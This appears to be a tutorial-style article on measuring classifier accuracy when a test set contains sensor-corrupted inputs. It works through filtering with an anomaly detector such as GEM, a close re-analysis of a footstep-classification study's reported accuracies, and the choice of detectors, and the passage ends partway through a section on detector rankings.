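# Evaluating classifiers on contaminated test sets: filtering with an anomaly detector and reporting accuracy with and without the filter

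## Contaminated test sets and what one accuracy figure hides

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, for example, emails into spam and not spam. To measure how well it does this, an evaluator runs it on a test set, a collection of inputs that were not used in its training and that people have already labeled with the correct classes. The classifier's accuracy is the fraction of its answers that match the labels. People use accuracy to predict how well the classifier will do in everyday use, and this prediction depends on the test inputs resembling the ones it will receive there.

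A contaminated test set is a labelled test set that mixes good and spoiled inputs without marking which is which. This can happen when a sensor breaks or noise gets in, and the spoiled inputs end up in the same folder as the good ones.

Suppose a depot wants a classifier to tell cars from trucks by their sound, using a microphone at its gate. A clerk writes down the type of each vehicle, so the labels are correct even when the sound is not. The test set holds 2,000 recordings. The microphone's cable came loose partway through collection, leaving a loud crackle in 400 of them. Those 400 are corrupted inputs, meaning that a fault such as sensor failure, noise or a recording error has altered them. The other 1,600 are nominal inputs, meaning that they come from the distribution the classifier is for (the usual mix of vehicles, recorded by a working microphone) and are free of the fault. The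 contamination share, π, is the corrupted fraction of the test set, here 20%. The evaluator has only the recordings and their labels, and doesn't know that any of the recordings are corrupted.

Here, "contamination" means corrupted inputs, where the labels are right but some of the recordings are not. The word has two other common meanings. It can mean that test items have leaked into a model's training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), for example, found that one public language model wrote out 96% of the problems in the coding test HumanEval, including the reference solutions. It can also mean wrong labels. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) report that about 12% of the original labels in the validation set of the image benchmark ImageNet are wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) puts the figure at 61% among the ImageNet images that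 all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong.

Such faults are common in recorded data. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (Hildenbrand, Diel and colleagues, 2026) simulates nine of them for a vehicle-noise benchmark, including dropouts, clipping and spikes. Each represents a failure that can occur in a real measurement chain. During recording for *Vibravox* (2024), a dataset of French speech, sensors slipped or malfunctioned, and someone occasionally forgot to fit a microphone. One of the dataset's filters kept a clean-speech recording only if the speech was more than 1.5 decibels louder than the silence around it.

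That works when people know what the fault sounds like. *Beyond Confusion* (2024) reports a less clear case from MHealth, a public benchmark for recognising activities from body-worn sensors. One participant's data contained a stretch of uniform, rapidly repeating movement that was labelled "null" but was confused with cycling because of its regular rhythm. Without synchronised video, the researchers could not find out where the pattern came from.

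The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) describes distribution shift as a change in the data distribution between training and deployment. In one kind, covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list sensor faults, such as a camera that starts to blur, among its causes. A bad cable may not fit this definition, because p(y|x) may change too. If the crackle drowns out cars and trucks alike, a noisy recording no longer points to either label. Most inputs in a contaminated test set still come from the right distribution, which makes the problem easy to miss.

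### Two classifiers with the same score

Statisticians usually treat such data as a mixture. Peter Huber's contamination model of 1964, the standard one according to *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (2025), writes the distribution of the data as

P = (1 − π)·P₀ + π·P₁

where P₀ is the nominal distribution and P₁ is whatever the fault produces. *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex* (2019) spells out the mechanism: for each observation, chance first decides, with probabilities 1 − π and π, whether it will be good or bad, and the observation then comes from P₀ or P₁ accordingly. At π = 20%, 2,000 such draws would contain 400 corrupted recordings, give or take about 18. A loose cable does not behave like that, of course. It spoils recordings in runs. The arithmetic below is unaffected, because it takes π to be the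 fraction actually present in the set, but margins of error do depend on it.

Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, describe a classifier's test data with the same mixture and the same symbol, π. In their setting, however, an input from the second source belongs to no class, and the classifier should refuse to answer. Here, a crackling recording of a truck still belongs to the truck class, so a classifier can be right or wrong about it, and accuracy on the corrupted inputs is meaningful.

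Write a₀ for the accuracy on nominal inputs and a₁ for the accuracy on corrupted ones. The right answers on the whole set are the right answers on the nominal inputs plus those on the corrupted inputs. Dividing by the size of the set gives the mixture identity:

whole-set accuracy = (1 − π)·a₀ + π·a₁

Whole-set accuracy is the accuracy on all test inputs, good and bad. Suppose there are two classifiers for the depot's gate. Classifier A is very good on clean sound but labels every crackling recording a truck, and half of the vehicles in those recordings were trucks. Classifier B relies on the engine's low rumble, a cruder clue that can mostly still be heard through the crackle.

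| | Nominal inputs (1,600) | Corrupted inputs (400) | Whole set (2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 1,520 right (95%) | 200 right (50%) | 1,720 right (86%) |
| Classifier B | 1,400 right (87.5%) | 320 right (80%) | 1,720 right (86%) |

A and B are tied on whole-set accuracy. A depot that has since mended the cable should prefer A, which makes 75 fewer mistakes per thousand vehicles on clean sound. The tie is a coincidence that depends on how long the cable stayed loose. If π is the share of the test set with crackle, A's lead over B in percentage points is 7.5·(1 − π) − 30·π, or 7.5 − 37.5·π, which is zero at π = 20%. Less crackle in the test set would have put A ahead, and more would have put B ahead, with no change to either classifier.

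Rearranging the identity gives the size of the error that comes from reading whole-set accuracy as accuracy on nominal inputs:

whole-set accuracy = a₀ − π·(a₀ − a₁)

The shortfall is 9 points for A and 1.5 for B. Contamination therefore lowers the score most for the classifier that is most sensitive to the fault, so an evaluator cannot ignore it when comparing classifiers.

Even if π is known, whole-set accuracy doesn't determine a₀. Suppose the depot's engineer works out from the maintenance log that exactly a fifth of the recordings crackle, but not which ones. A whole-set accuracy of 86% then fits any a₀ from 82.5% (if the classifier is right on every corrupted recording) to 100% (if it is right on 30% of them). This is because the figure gives only one equation for two unknowns, the accuracies on clean and corrupted recordings, and π is usually unknown too.

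Hildenbrand and colleagues give an extreme example of the same averaging, from the related task of telling clean recordings from faulty ones. In a set of 90 clean and 10 corrupted recordings, a system that labels everything clean has an accuracy of 0.90 but detects none of the faults. To correct for this, they use balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on the two groups, which is 0.50 here. They could compute it because they had injected the faults themselves and knew where each one was.

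The same problem limits the usual advice to break results down by subgroup. *meval* (2025), which presents a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, points out that aggregate scores often conceal failures on specific recording devices, and recommends separate scores for attributes such as device and scanning protocol. This is possible only if those attributes were recorded. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) addresses cases where the recorded attributes miss what matters, and uses subgroup discovery to look for groups on which a model does much worse. An anomaly detector can also supply the missing attribute, and it can do so from the inputs alone, without using the classifier's errors.

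### What the evaluator can observe

An anomaly detector is a rule that gives each input an anomaly score and flags the input if the score exceeds a threshold. It needs reference data, the inputs from which it learns what is normal; at the depot these might be recordings from the first weeks, before the cable worked loose. The evaluator then sets the threshold with calibration data, further nominal inputs held out for that purpose and no other. Two rates describe the outcome. The false-alarm rate, α, is the fraction of nominal inputs that the detector flags, and the detection rate, d, is the fraction of corrupted inputs that it flags. The evaluator chooses α. Nobody chooses d, which depends on how different the corrupted inputs look to the detector, and a contaminated test set offers no direct way to measure it. (Anyone going on to Franc and colleagues should watch the vocabulary. They treat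 nominal inputs as the positives, so their "false positive rate" is the share of outside inputs that get accepted, which corresponds to 1 − d and not to α.)

Running the detector splits the test set in two. The inputs it accepts form the nominal subset and the inputs it removes form the flagged subset. The flagged share, r, is the fraction of the whole test set that it flags. All of this is countable, and so is the classifier's accuracy on each part, which gives the observed-subset identity:

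whole-set accuracy = (1 − r)·(accuracy on the nominal subset) + r·(accuracy on the flagged subset)

Suppose the depot's detector runs at a false-alarm rate of 5% and flags 360 of the 2,000 recordings, so that r = 18%. Classifier A is right on 1,504 of the 1,640 accepted recordings (91.7%) and on 216 of the 360 flagged ones (60%). The weighted average, 0.82 × 91.7% + 0.18 × 60%, is again 86%. Classifier B is right on 87.0% of the accepted recordings and 81.7% of the flagged ones. The two classifiers tie on overall accuracy, but accuracy on the accepted recordings correctly ranks A above B.

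The two identities have the same form, but the first splits the recordings by whether the fault corrupted them and the second by whether the detector flagged them. The detector let 120 crackling recordings through and flagged 80 sound ones, so A's accuracy is 91.7% on the recordings the detector passed and 60% on those it flagged, compared with 95% on nominal inputs and 50% on corrupted ones. (These figures assume that, within both the nominal and corrupted groups, the detector's choices are independent of whether the classifier is right.) The two splits would match only if α were zero and d were 100%, in which case r would equal π. However, r can equal π without the splits matching, because a detector can flag exactly 400 recordings and have many of the wrong ones.

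The terms of the mixture identity depend on the fault and would be the same if no detector existed. The observed-subset identity holds for any split of the test set. If 360 recordings were flagged at random, or if every recording made on a Tuesday were flagged, the weighted average would still be 86%. Getting the correct total is therefore no evidence that the detector has found the crackle.

Even a clear gap between the two subsets needs careful interpretation. In *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets*, Shah, Van Tricht and colleagues (2026) looked for wrong labels rather than corrupted inputs. They scored crop-mapping models on the full held-out data and again with detector-flagged points removed or given less weight. Giving these points less weight raised the measured scores of nearly every model, but the researchers note that this test alone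 cannot distinguish mislabelled points from correctly labelled ones that are hard to classify. The same problem arises when a crackle detector also flags faint recordings of distant vehicles.

### Where the corruption sits

Training data can be faulty too, and then the problem changes. Xie, Nasrabadi and Hero (2016), in *Robust training on approximated minimal-entropy set*, sort the methods of supervised learning by which of the two sets contains corruption:

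| | Training data uncorrupted | Training data corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| **Test data uncorrupted** | Classical learning algorithms | Robust classification and training |
| **Test data corrupted** | Anomaly detection | Domain adaptation and transfer learning |

If both the training and test sets are clean, ordinary test accuracy estimates a₀ directly. If only the training set contains faults, robust training can limit the influence of the bad examples on the classifier. Researchers in that area commonly assume a clean test set so that test error remains an unbiased estimate of error on nominal data. If only the test set contains faults, a detector can separate the bad inputs from the good, with the clean training data as its reference. If both sets contain faults, domain adaptation methods can carry a classifier over from one distribution to another, but the two sets may have different rates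 of corruption, and clean reference data may be hard to find.

The table sorts ways of building a classifier or detector. Evaluation on a contaminated test set is a problem for the whole bottom row, and real data do not always fit the cell a paper has chosen. An earlier version of the work, Xie, Nasrabadi and Hero's *Learning to classify with possible sensor failures* (2015), explicitly excluded corruption in both the training and test sets. In the 2016 paper, Xie and colleagues still place their method under robust training, but they tried it on field recordings of footsteps that had faults in both sets. They therefore ran a detector over the test recordings at a 5% false-alarm rate and reported accuracy with and without the flagged ones. On one sensor, two rival methods scored 70.0% and 70.2% on the whole test set, and 76.0% and 72.5% on the accepted recordings, with wide margins of error.

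Their notion of an anomalous measurement includes both corrupted inputs and observations "occurring too rarely to be useful in training a classifier". A vintage fire engine at the depot gate would be an example of the second kind. The recording is intact and the input is nominal, but a detector may well flag it.

### The procedure

An evaluator who suspects a contaminated test set can proceed as follows.

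1. Choose an anomaly detector and the reference data from which it learns what is normal.
2. Fix a false-alarm rate and set the detector's threshold on calibration data to match it.
3. Run the detector over the test set, without consulting the classifier's answers, and note the flagged share.
4. Check the detector on inputs whose corruption is known, for instance clean recordings with crackle added on purpose.
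5. Compute the classifier's accuracy on the nominal subset and on the whole set, each with a standard error.
6. Report both accuracies together with the detector, the false-alarm rate and the flagged share.

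## The footstep study that reported both results

In the October 2016 version of their footstep paper, Xie and colleagues followed much of the procedure above and reported every classifier's accuracy with and without the filter, each with a standard error. They didn't report what share of the test set the detector flagged, but readers can calculate a minimum from the two accuracies.

### The recordings

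The footstep recordings come from the US Army Research Laboratory. Huang, Damarla and Hasegawa-Johnson explain in *Multi-Sensory Features for Personnel Detection at Border Crossings* that a system for detecting people at a border has to distinguish them from four-legged animals, or it will keep raising false alarms.

*Collaborative Multi-sensor Classification via Sparsity-based Representation* (2014) describes how the laboratory collected footstep data, using two sets of nine sensors to record 68 round-trip runs over two days. In 34 runs, people walked, jogged or ran past, alone or in groups. In the other 34, they led animals, including horses, dogs, a mule and a donkey. Recordings of wild animals on their own would have suited the purpose better, but they are hard to get. Even a perfect estimate of accuracy on nominal inputs would therefore apply to a stand-in task, distinguishing people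 without animals from people leading them.

Xie and colleagues used only the four acoustic sensors, which picked up background noise and failed intermittently. They describe sensors 3 and 4 as highly corrupted, and the signal from sensor 4 is visibly very noisy. They count 84 "subjects" without animals and 66 with them, and cut each into 24 segments that overlap by 75%, so the 24 segments span less than seven segment lengths of sound. For training, they drew 25 subjects from each class at random, which gave 1,200 segments. The other 100 subjects formed the test set, with 1,416 segments of people alone and 984 of people leading animals. A classifier that always predicted "human alone" would be right on 59% of the test segments.

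If the 150 subjects all come from those 68 runs, some runs must have supplied more than one subject. A random split by subject could then divide a run between the training and test sets, which would make the test easier than testing on new walkers.

The researchers took the 1.5 seconds with the strongest signal from each segment. They summarised it with mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), a standard description of how a sound's energy spreads across frequencies. This gave 13 coefficients for each of 150 short windows, or 1,950 numbers. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of numbers that vary most, to reduce these to 50 while keeping 85% of the total power. A classifier that used all four sensors received four sets of 50 numbers joined end to end, or 200 in total.

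### The methods they compared

Two of the methods have no protection against faulty training data. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side, and its kernel version allows a curved boundary. Maximum entropy discrimination (MED) learns a probability distribution over many boundaries and averages their predictions. It includes the SVM as a special case.

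Robust outlier detection (ROD), which Xu, Crammer and Schuurmans introduced in 2006, can discount training examples that look like outliers. The user has to set the proportion of outliers in advance through a parameter, ρ. Xie and colleagues report results for ρ = 0.02 and ρ = 0.2. Of the values they tried between 0.01 and 1, 0.2 worked best on the footsteps. But 0.02 worked best in a simulation in the same paper, where between a fifth and a half of the training points were anomalous, so a sensible value is hard to guess. If they judged "best" by accuracy on the test set, the comparison gives ROD an advantage.

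GEM+SVM works in two stages. Geometric entropy minimisation (GEM), an anomaly detector that scores an input by its distance from nearby reference inputs, first removes 5% of the training segments. An SVM then trains on the rest. (In the text the researchers call this method GEM+MED, but their tables have SVM.)

GEM-MED, their own method, looks for anomalies and for the class boundary at the same time. It gives each training segment n a weight ηₙ between 0 and 1, which expresses how far to trust that segment. It then searches for a probability distribution q over boundaries and weights that

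minimises KL(q ‖ p₀)

while meeting three conditions on average:

- ηₙ·(ξₙ − yₙ·f(xₙ)) ≤ 0 for every training segment
- Σ ηₙ·dₙ / |T| ≤ γ for each class
- Σ ηₙ / |T| ≥ β̂ for each class

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q departs from a prior distribution p₀, and |T| is the number of training segments. The correct class yₙ is +1 or −1, and the sign of f(xₙ) is the predicted class for segment n. The condition with ξₙ requires a correct prediction with some margin, but it doesn't constrain segments with a weight of zero. The condition with dₙ, the segment's distance from its neighbours in the same class, caps the weighted total distance, so isolated segments tend to lose weight. The condition with β̂ sets a minimum total weight, since otherwise the method could satisfy the other conditions by giving every segment a weight of zero.

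After training, a new segment x gets the class given by the sign of

Σ η̂ₙ·λₙ·yₙ·K(x, xₙ)

where K measures how similar two segments are, λₙ is the influence that training assigned to segment n, and η̂ₙ is its estimated weight. A training segment with a weight near zero has almost no say. According to Xie and colleagues, this is the advantage over GEM+SVM, in which the detector works without knowing where the class boundary will run. Corrupted segments near the boundary can slip past it and bend the boundary.

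In the simulation, the researchers could test on 4,000 points generated without corruption, so one accuracy per method was enough. They had no uncorrupted test set for the field recordings.

### The two accuracies

Xie and colleagues ran the GEM detector over the test recordings at a 5% false-alarm rate to get "a test set with few anomalies", which they call the nominal test set. They also call it clean in a table caption, but filtering with a detector can't guarantee that every anomaly is removed. It is a nominal subset in the sense defined earlier.

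The study's accuracy for the "corrupted" test set covers all 2,400 segments, good and bad. Anyone who mistakes it for accuracy on the removed segments alone will greatly overestimate how well the classifiers handle faults.

The table gives both accuracies in percent, with standard errors, for all four sensors together and for sensor 3 alone.

| Method | All sensors, nominal subset | All sensors, whole set | Sensor 3, nominal subset | Sensor 3, whole set |
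|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SVM | 75.9 ± 7.5 | 70.8 ± 8.8 | 60.5 ± 14.2 | 50.7 ± 10.0 |
| Kernel MED | 78.6 ± 5.1 | 71.0 ± 8.5 | 60.0 ± 13.1 | 52.0 ± 10.5 |
| ROD-0.02 | 79.2 ± 3.7 | 73.6 ± 7.2 | 63.2 ± 5.4 | 56.8 ± 8.5 |
| ROD-0.2 | 79.8 ± 2.5 | 74.8 ± 6.9 | 67.6 ± 4.2 | 56.9 ± 7.3 |
| GEM+SVM | 75.2 ± 3.3 | 75.1 ± 3.3 | 56.5 ± 3.5 | 56.5 ± 3.5 |
| GEM-MED | 84.0 ± 2.3 | 76.8 ± 2.5 | 66.8 ± 4.5 | 60.1 ± 5.3 |

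With all four sensors, GEM-MED is the most accurate method on both the nominal subset and the whole set, but its lead is much smaller on the whole set. Its lead over ROD-0.2 falls from 4.2 points to 2.0, and its lead over GEM+SVM falls from 8.8 points to 1.7, which is less than either method's standard error.

The GEM+SVM entries look odd. On sensor 3 they are identical with and without the filter, including the error, while every other method loses between 6.4 and 10.7 points. With all sensors, GEM+SVM loses 0.1 point and the others lose at least 5. The method may be about as accurate on the removed segments as on the rest, but a copying error would also explain the sensor 3 figures.

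Always choosing the larger class would score 59% on the whole set, which makes 59% a useful baseline. Six methods on five sensor arrangements (each of the four sensors alone, then all four together) give 30 whole-set accuracies, and nine of them fall below 59%. On sensor 3, only GEM-MED beats the baseline, by about one point. The classifiers trained on equal numbers from each class, so they had no reason to favour the larger one, but some of the whole-set comparisons are between methods that score worse than a constant answer would.

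On sensor 3, the filter also changes which of the two leading methods is more accurate. ROD-0.2 is ahead on the nominal subset, 67.6% to 66.8%, but GEM-MED is ahead on the whole set, 60.1% to 56.9%. GEM-MED must therefore have done better on the removed segments, by about 12.5 points if the detector removed 30% of all segments. The depot's classifiers A and B differ in the same way, with one better on clean sound and the other on crackle. However, the gaps on sensor 3 are smaller than the standard errors, so they are only weak evidence that the two methods differ in this way.

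With all four sensors, GEM-MED's lead over ROD-0.2 is smaller on the whole test set than on the nominal subset. By the same arithmetic, it must have had a smaller lead, or none, on the removed segments. Unless the detector removed more than 52% of the test set, GEM-MED was less accurate than ROD-0.2 on those segments. GEM-MED is still more accurate overall when the anomalous segments are back in the test set, as Xie and colleagues write, but this doesn't show that it handles anomalous segments better.

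### How much the detector removed

Write N for accuracy on the nominal subset, W for whole-set accuracy and F for accuracy on the flagged subset. F cannot be negative, so by the observed-subset identity W is at least (1 − r)·N. Rearranging gives a minimum for the flagged share, r:

r ≥ 1 − W/N

For GEM-MED with all four sensors, the minimum share of the test set removed is 1 − 76.8/84.0, or 8.6%, which is about 206 segments. For kernel SVM on sensor 3, it is 1 − 50.7/60.5, or 16.2%, which is about 389 segments. Removing 5% of the test set would have taken out 120 segments.

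The nominal subset depends on the detector and not on the classifier, so all methods on a given sensor arrangement presumably faced the same one. In that case the largest minimum from any method applies to all of them:

| Sensors | Minimum flagged share | Method that gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% | Kernel SVM |
| 2 | 11.6% | ROD-0.02 |
| 3 | 16.2% | Kernel SVM |
| 4 | 8.2% | GEM+SVM |
| All four | 9.7% | Kernel MED |

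The true shares are probably much higher, because each minimum assumes the classifier got every removed segment wrong. If GEM-MED with all four sensors was right on half of the removed segments, the rate expected by chance, the detector removed 21% of the test set. The same assumption for ROD-0.2 on sensor 3 gives 61%. So either the detector removed most of the sensor 3 segments, or ROD-0.2 did worse than chance on the removed ones. A classifier can do worse than chance if a fault pushes it towards one answer and most of the faulty segments belong to the other class.

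All this assumes that both accuracies come from the same runs. If they come from separate runs, part of the gap could be due to chance. This is a serious concern for kernel SVM on sensor 3, where the standard errors are 14.2 and 10.0 points, and a smaller one for GEM-MED with all sensors, where they are 2.3 and 2.5.

A 5% false-alarm rate doesn't limit removals to 5% because it applies only to nominal inputs. At the depot, the 280 crackling recordings that the detector caught brought the flagged share to 18%. If the footstep detector kept to its 5%, the remaining flags fell on corrupted segments, and this in turn gives a minimum for the contamination share:

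π ≥ (r − 0.05) / 0.95

That comes to 11.8% on sensor 3 and 4.9% with all four sensors, even if the detector caught every fault.

However, the detector may have flagged far more than the intended 5% of good segments among the new subjects. Xie and colleagues set the threshold by holding out one training segment at a time, and the training set itself contained faults. The published accuracies are equally consistent with a detector that found many faults and one that raised many false alarms.

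Without the flagged share, readers also can't tell how many segments of each class remained in the nominal subset, so they have no baseline for judging accuracy on it. Suppose the detector removed only the minimum 16.2% of segments on sensor 3. If all the removed segments came from people leading animals, always answering "human alone" would score 70% on the rest, higher than any of the six methods. If they all came from people alone, it would score 51%. Reporting the two class counts for the nominal subset would have supplied the baseline, and reporting r would also have let readers calculate F from the identity.

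### GEM as both filter and contestant

GEM, the filter that selected the nominal subset, is also part of the winning method, GEM-MED. GEM accepts segments that lie close to the training data, and GEM-MED learns mostly from training segments that lie close to one another. The filter may therefore have kept the kind of segment that GEM-MED classifies best.

If so, filtering should raise GEM-MED's accuracy by more than that of ROD-0.2, which doesn't use GEM. With all four sensors, GEM-MED gains 7.2 points and ROD-0.2 gains 5.0. On sensor 4, they gain 5.1 and 3.4, and on sensor 1 the gains are nearly equal, at 5.9 and 6.0. But ROD-0.2 gains more on sensor 2 (8.4 against 5.8) and sensor 3 (10.7 against 6.7). The gains don't consistently favour GEM-MED, although they do in the all-sensor result, which most readers will remember. A filter unrelated to any of the methods would have avoided the question.

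### The unused ground truth

Xie and colleagues also report how well GEM-MED and ROD detect anomalies in the combined training and test data, scored against what they call "ground truth anomalies". With all sensors, GEM-MED reaches 88.5 ± 4.1% and ROD-0.2 reaches 63.3 ± 5.5%. On sensor 3, they reach 72.8% and 48.1%, and on sensor 2 they are nearly equal at 63.4% and 63.5%.

The footstep study reports "detection accuracy" without defining it. The term probably means the share of anomalies found, because ROD-0.02 scores only 5.3% on sensor 3, and a method that treats about 2% of segments as outliers could hardly be wrong about 95% of all segments. High scores of this kind are easier to get by flagging many segments, so they mean little without a false-alarm rate.

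The existence of a ground truth is more puzzling. Xie and colleagues don't explain who marked the anomalies or by what rule. If the marks were good enough to grade a detector, the researchers could also have used them to divide the test set and report accuracy on nominal and corrupted segments directly. They used GEM for the split instead and give no detection score for GEM on its own, so the rate at which it detected anomalies when producing the nominal subset is unknown.

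It may well have been low on sensor 2, because the anomalies there seem to come in concentrated bursts. Xie and colleagues explain in a 2014 conference paper that many of these anomalies lie in dense regions of the data, whereas GEM assumes that anomalies are sparse. A detector that looks for isolated points will tend to accept a tight cluster of anomalies, so the nominal subset for sensor 2 may well contain many of them.

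### Four versions of one table

The accuracies for the nominal subset were published before any description of the filter. The 2014 conference paper reports the same accuracies and standard errors as the later versions for kernel MED, both settings of ROD, and GEM-MED, but it doesn't mention filtering the test set. It also describes different features, with 200 coefficients per segment instead of the 1,950 in the later versions.

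In February 2016, Xie and colleagues revised the paper under its original title, added columns for kernel SVM and GEM+SVM, and now described the test set as uncorrupted. The October version repeats this table, now captioned as results for the nominal test set, and adds a table for the whole set beside it. Xie's 2017 doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, *Robust Learning from Multiple Information Sources*, keeps the October figures and wording, so that account is the final one.

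The simplest explanation is that the researchers had filtered the test set all along and didn't say so until October. There is a hint of this in the February text, which says that they multiplied each GEM+SVM error by the ratio of the screened data set's size to the original test set's size to make the comparison fair. The October version drops that remark but keeps the numbers. If they still include the adjustment, GEM+SVM's reported accuracy on the nominal subset is too high. For instance, if a tenth of the segments were removed, a printed error of 24.8% would correspond to an actual error of 27.6%, and the accuracy would be 72.4% instead of 75.2%.

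Alternatively, the table may have originally reported results for the full test set, with its caption added later. But then it would be hard to explain why the full-set figures in October are several points lower. The October text and the thesis are the best guide to what the researchers did, but this history is a reason not to rely on differences of a few points.

### Screening and classifying separately

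Xie and colleagues write that running a detector over the test inputs first and then classifying those that pass is "obviously not optimal". They would prefer a method that deals with anomalies in the training and test data jointly, but leave it for future work. Xie repeats the point in the thesis.

Using the classifier to help decide which inputs to remove makes sense in a deployed system, since the position of the class boundary may help identify faulty inputs. It would be risky in an evaluation, because the classifier could raise its own score by removing inputs that are hard for it to classify. A separate detector may miss more faults, but it allows every classifier to be tested on the same inputs.

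## Choosing the anomaly detector and its reference data

*Geometric entropy minimization (GEM) for anomaly detection and localization* (Hero, 2006) introduced the detector that Xie and colleagues later ran on the footstep data. GEM needs only examples of normal inputs. It finds the region where these are concentrated and flags inputs outside it.

### How GEM works

Each recording is a point in a space with one coordinate for every number that describes it. GEM aims for the region with the smallest entropy among those that contain at least 1 − α of the nominal distribution. For any distribution with an ordinary density, this is also the region with the smallest volume. At α = 5%, it is the smallest region that holds 95% of good recordings, and the other 5% fall outside it as false alarms.

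Nobody knows the nominal distribution exactly, so Hero approximates the region with the reference data:

1. Take n reference points and set K = (1 − α)·n.
2. For any subset of K points, link each point to its k nearest neighbours in the subset. Raise the length of each link to a fixed power and add up the results.
3. Find the subset with the smallest total. Its points lie in the densest parts of the data, and as n grows they settle on the region described above.
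4. To test a new input, add it to the reference points and search again. Flag the input if the winning subset leaves it out.

With 100 reference points and α = 5%, step 3 has about 75 million subsets to choose from, and the search starts again for every test input. Hero's experiments therefore used a leave-one-out version, which removes one point at a time and flags the test input if removing it shortens the links more than removing any other point does. This is much faster, but the number of reference points, n, then fixes the false-alarm rate at about 1/(n + 1). Sricharan and Hero point out in *Efficient anomaly detection using bipartite k-NN graphs* (2011) that raising the rate requires discarding reference data. By their formula, a rate of 5% leaves 19 points.

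Their own version splits the normal data into two parts. For each point in the first part, it measures the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in the second part, and it does the same for the test input. It flags the test input if at least 1 − α of the first part's distances are smaller. In the terms used here, the second part is the reference data and the first part is the calibration data. The first part's distances need computing only once, which saves a lot of time. In a simulation, 500 test inputs took 97 milliseconds in total, while the leave-one-out version took 60 milliseconds for each one. (That makes 30 seconds, not the 3 seconds printed in the paper, so one of the figures is a slip.)

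### Three recordings scored by hand

Suppose two numbers describe each recording at the depot, the strength of its rumble and the strength of its hiss. Five good reference recordings lie at (2, 2), (2, 3), (3, 2), (3, 3) and (6, 2). With k = 2, a test recording's anomaly score is its distance to the second-nearest reference recording.

| Test recording | Rumble, hiss | Distance to nearest | Distance to second-nearest (score) |
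|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 3, 4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Vintage fire engine | 8, 3 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Car with crackle | 3, 8 | 5.0 | 5.1 |

If 95% of the calibration recordings score below 3, the detector accepts the ordinary car and flags the other two. The intact fire engine recording scores almost the same as the crackle.

The scores depend on the units. Dividing every hiss value by five would cut the crackle's score from 5.1 to 1.2 and leave the fire engine's at 5.0. Someone who suspects a noisy cable should therefore make sure the detector's inputs are scaled so that noise noticeably affects the scores.

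### When GEM is the best possible detector

Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, restate the classical result that, at any false-alarm rate, no score detects more corrupted inputs than the likelihood ratio p₁(x)/p₀(x), where p₀ is the density of nominal inputs and p₁ that of corrupted ones. An evaluator rarely knows p₁. But if corrupted inputs are spread evenly over the input space, p₁ is constant, and the ratio is highest where p₀ is lowest. The best strategy is then to flag low-density points, as GEM tries to do.

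Hero states this as a theorem. If a fraction ε of the inputs comes from a uniform distribution and the rest are nominal, flagging everything outside the smallest region is the uniformly most powerful test, meaning that no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects more, whatever the value of ε. (The theorem also requires that the nominal density have no flat stretches.) The expected flagged share is

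r = (1 − ε)·α + ε·(1 − V)

where V is the region's volume as a fraction of the whole space. Here ε plays the part of the contamination share, and 1 − V is the detection rate. In one of Hero's simulations the nominal points form a round cloud in a unit square, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction. At α = 5% the region covers 19% of the square, so even the best test misses 19% of the uniform anomalies.

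Recordings that crackle because of a loose cable resemble one another, so they aren't scattered evenly and probably form a clump. The detector catches nearly all of them if the clump lies outside the region and almost none if it lies inside. The theorem makes GEM a sensible default when the fault is completely unknown, but it doesn't guarantee how well GEM will detect a loose cable.

### Detectors built on deep networks

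For images and sound, most current detectors rely on a neural network. One family passes each input through a trained network, takes the numbers from a late layer (the features) and measures their distance from the features of the reference data. This can be the distance to the nearest neighbours or the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the features vary together.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such a detector establishes only whether an input's features are unusual, not whether the input itself is. A network can learn to separate a few classes without keeping information irrelevant to that task. The researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs, whose features overlapped heavily with those of cats. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537. AUROC is the probability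 that a detector gives a random outside input a higher anomaly score than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance. At the depot, a network trained to tell cars from trucks may have learned to ignore hiss, and a detector that uses its features could then miss the crackle.

Choosing better features for the detector is hard without knowing how the test set is contaminated. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful feature directions, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average for networks trained on ImageNet. But they needed examples of the out-of-distribution inputs to find those directions, and the directions that worked best for one kind of input made other kinds harder to detect.

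Another family of detectors models the inputs themselves. Density methods estimate how probable an input is under the normal data. Reconstruction methods train a network to compress and rebuild normal inputs, then flag inputs that the network rebuilds poorly. Both can pick up hiss or blur that a classifier's features leave out. However, Li and colleagues cite several findings that some generative models assign higher likelihood to inputs from outside the normal data than to normal ones. Reconstruction can also miss simple faults, such as a microphone dropping out, because the network may rebuild the silence perfectly.

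The last family uses the classifier's own outputs. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability that the classifier gives to its top class, and a recording with a low value counts as anomalous. This catches faults that leave the classifier undecided but misses those that make it confident in one answer. If classifier A confidently labels crackling recordings as trucks, MSP will accept them all. It may also flag good recordings of large vans, because they sound a bit like both classes.

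### Rankings that don't carry over

Benchmarks can't determine which detector to use, because the ranking of detectors changes with the data. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, tested seven detectors on seventeen image datasets. They report the share of outside inputs that a detector accepts when it accepts 95% of normal ones (1 − d at α = 5%). For every detector, this share was at least 89% on at least one dataset, so the detection rate d there was at most 11%.

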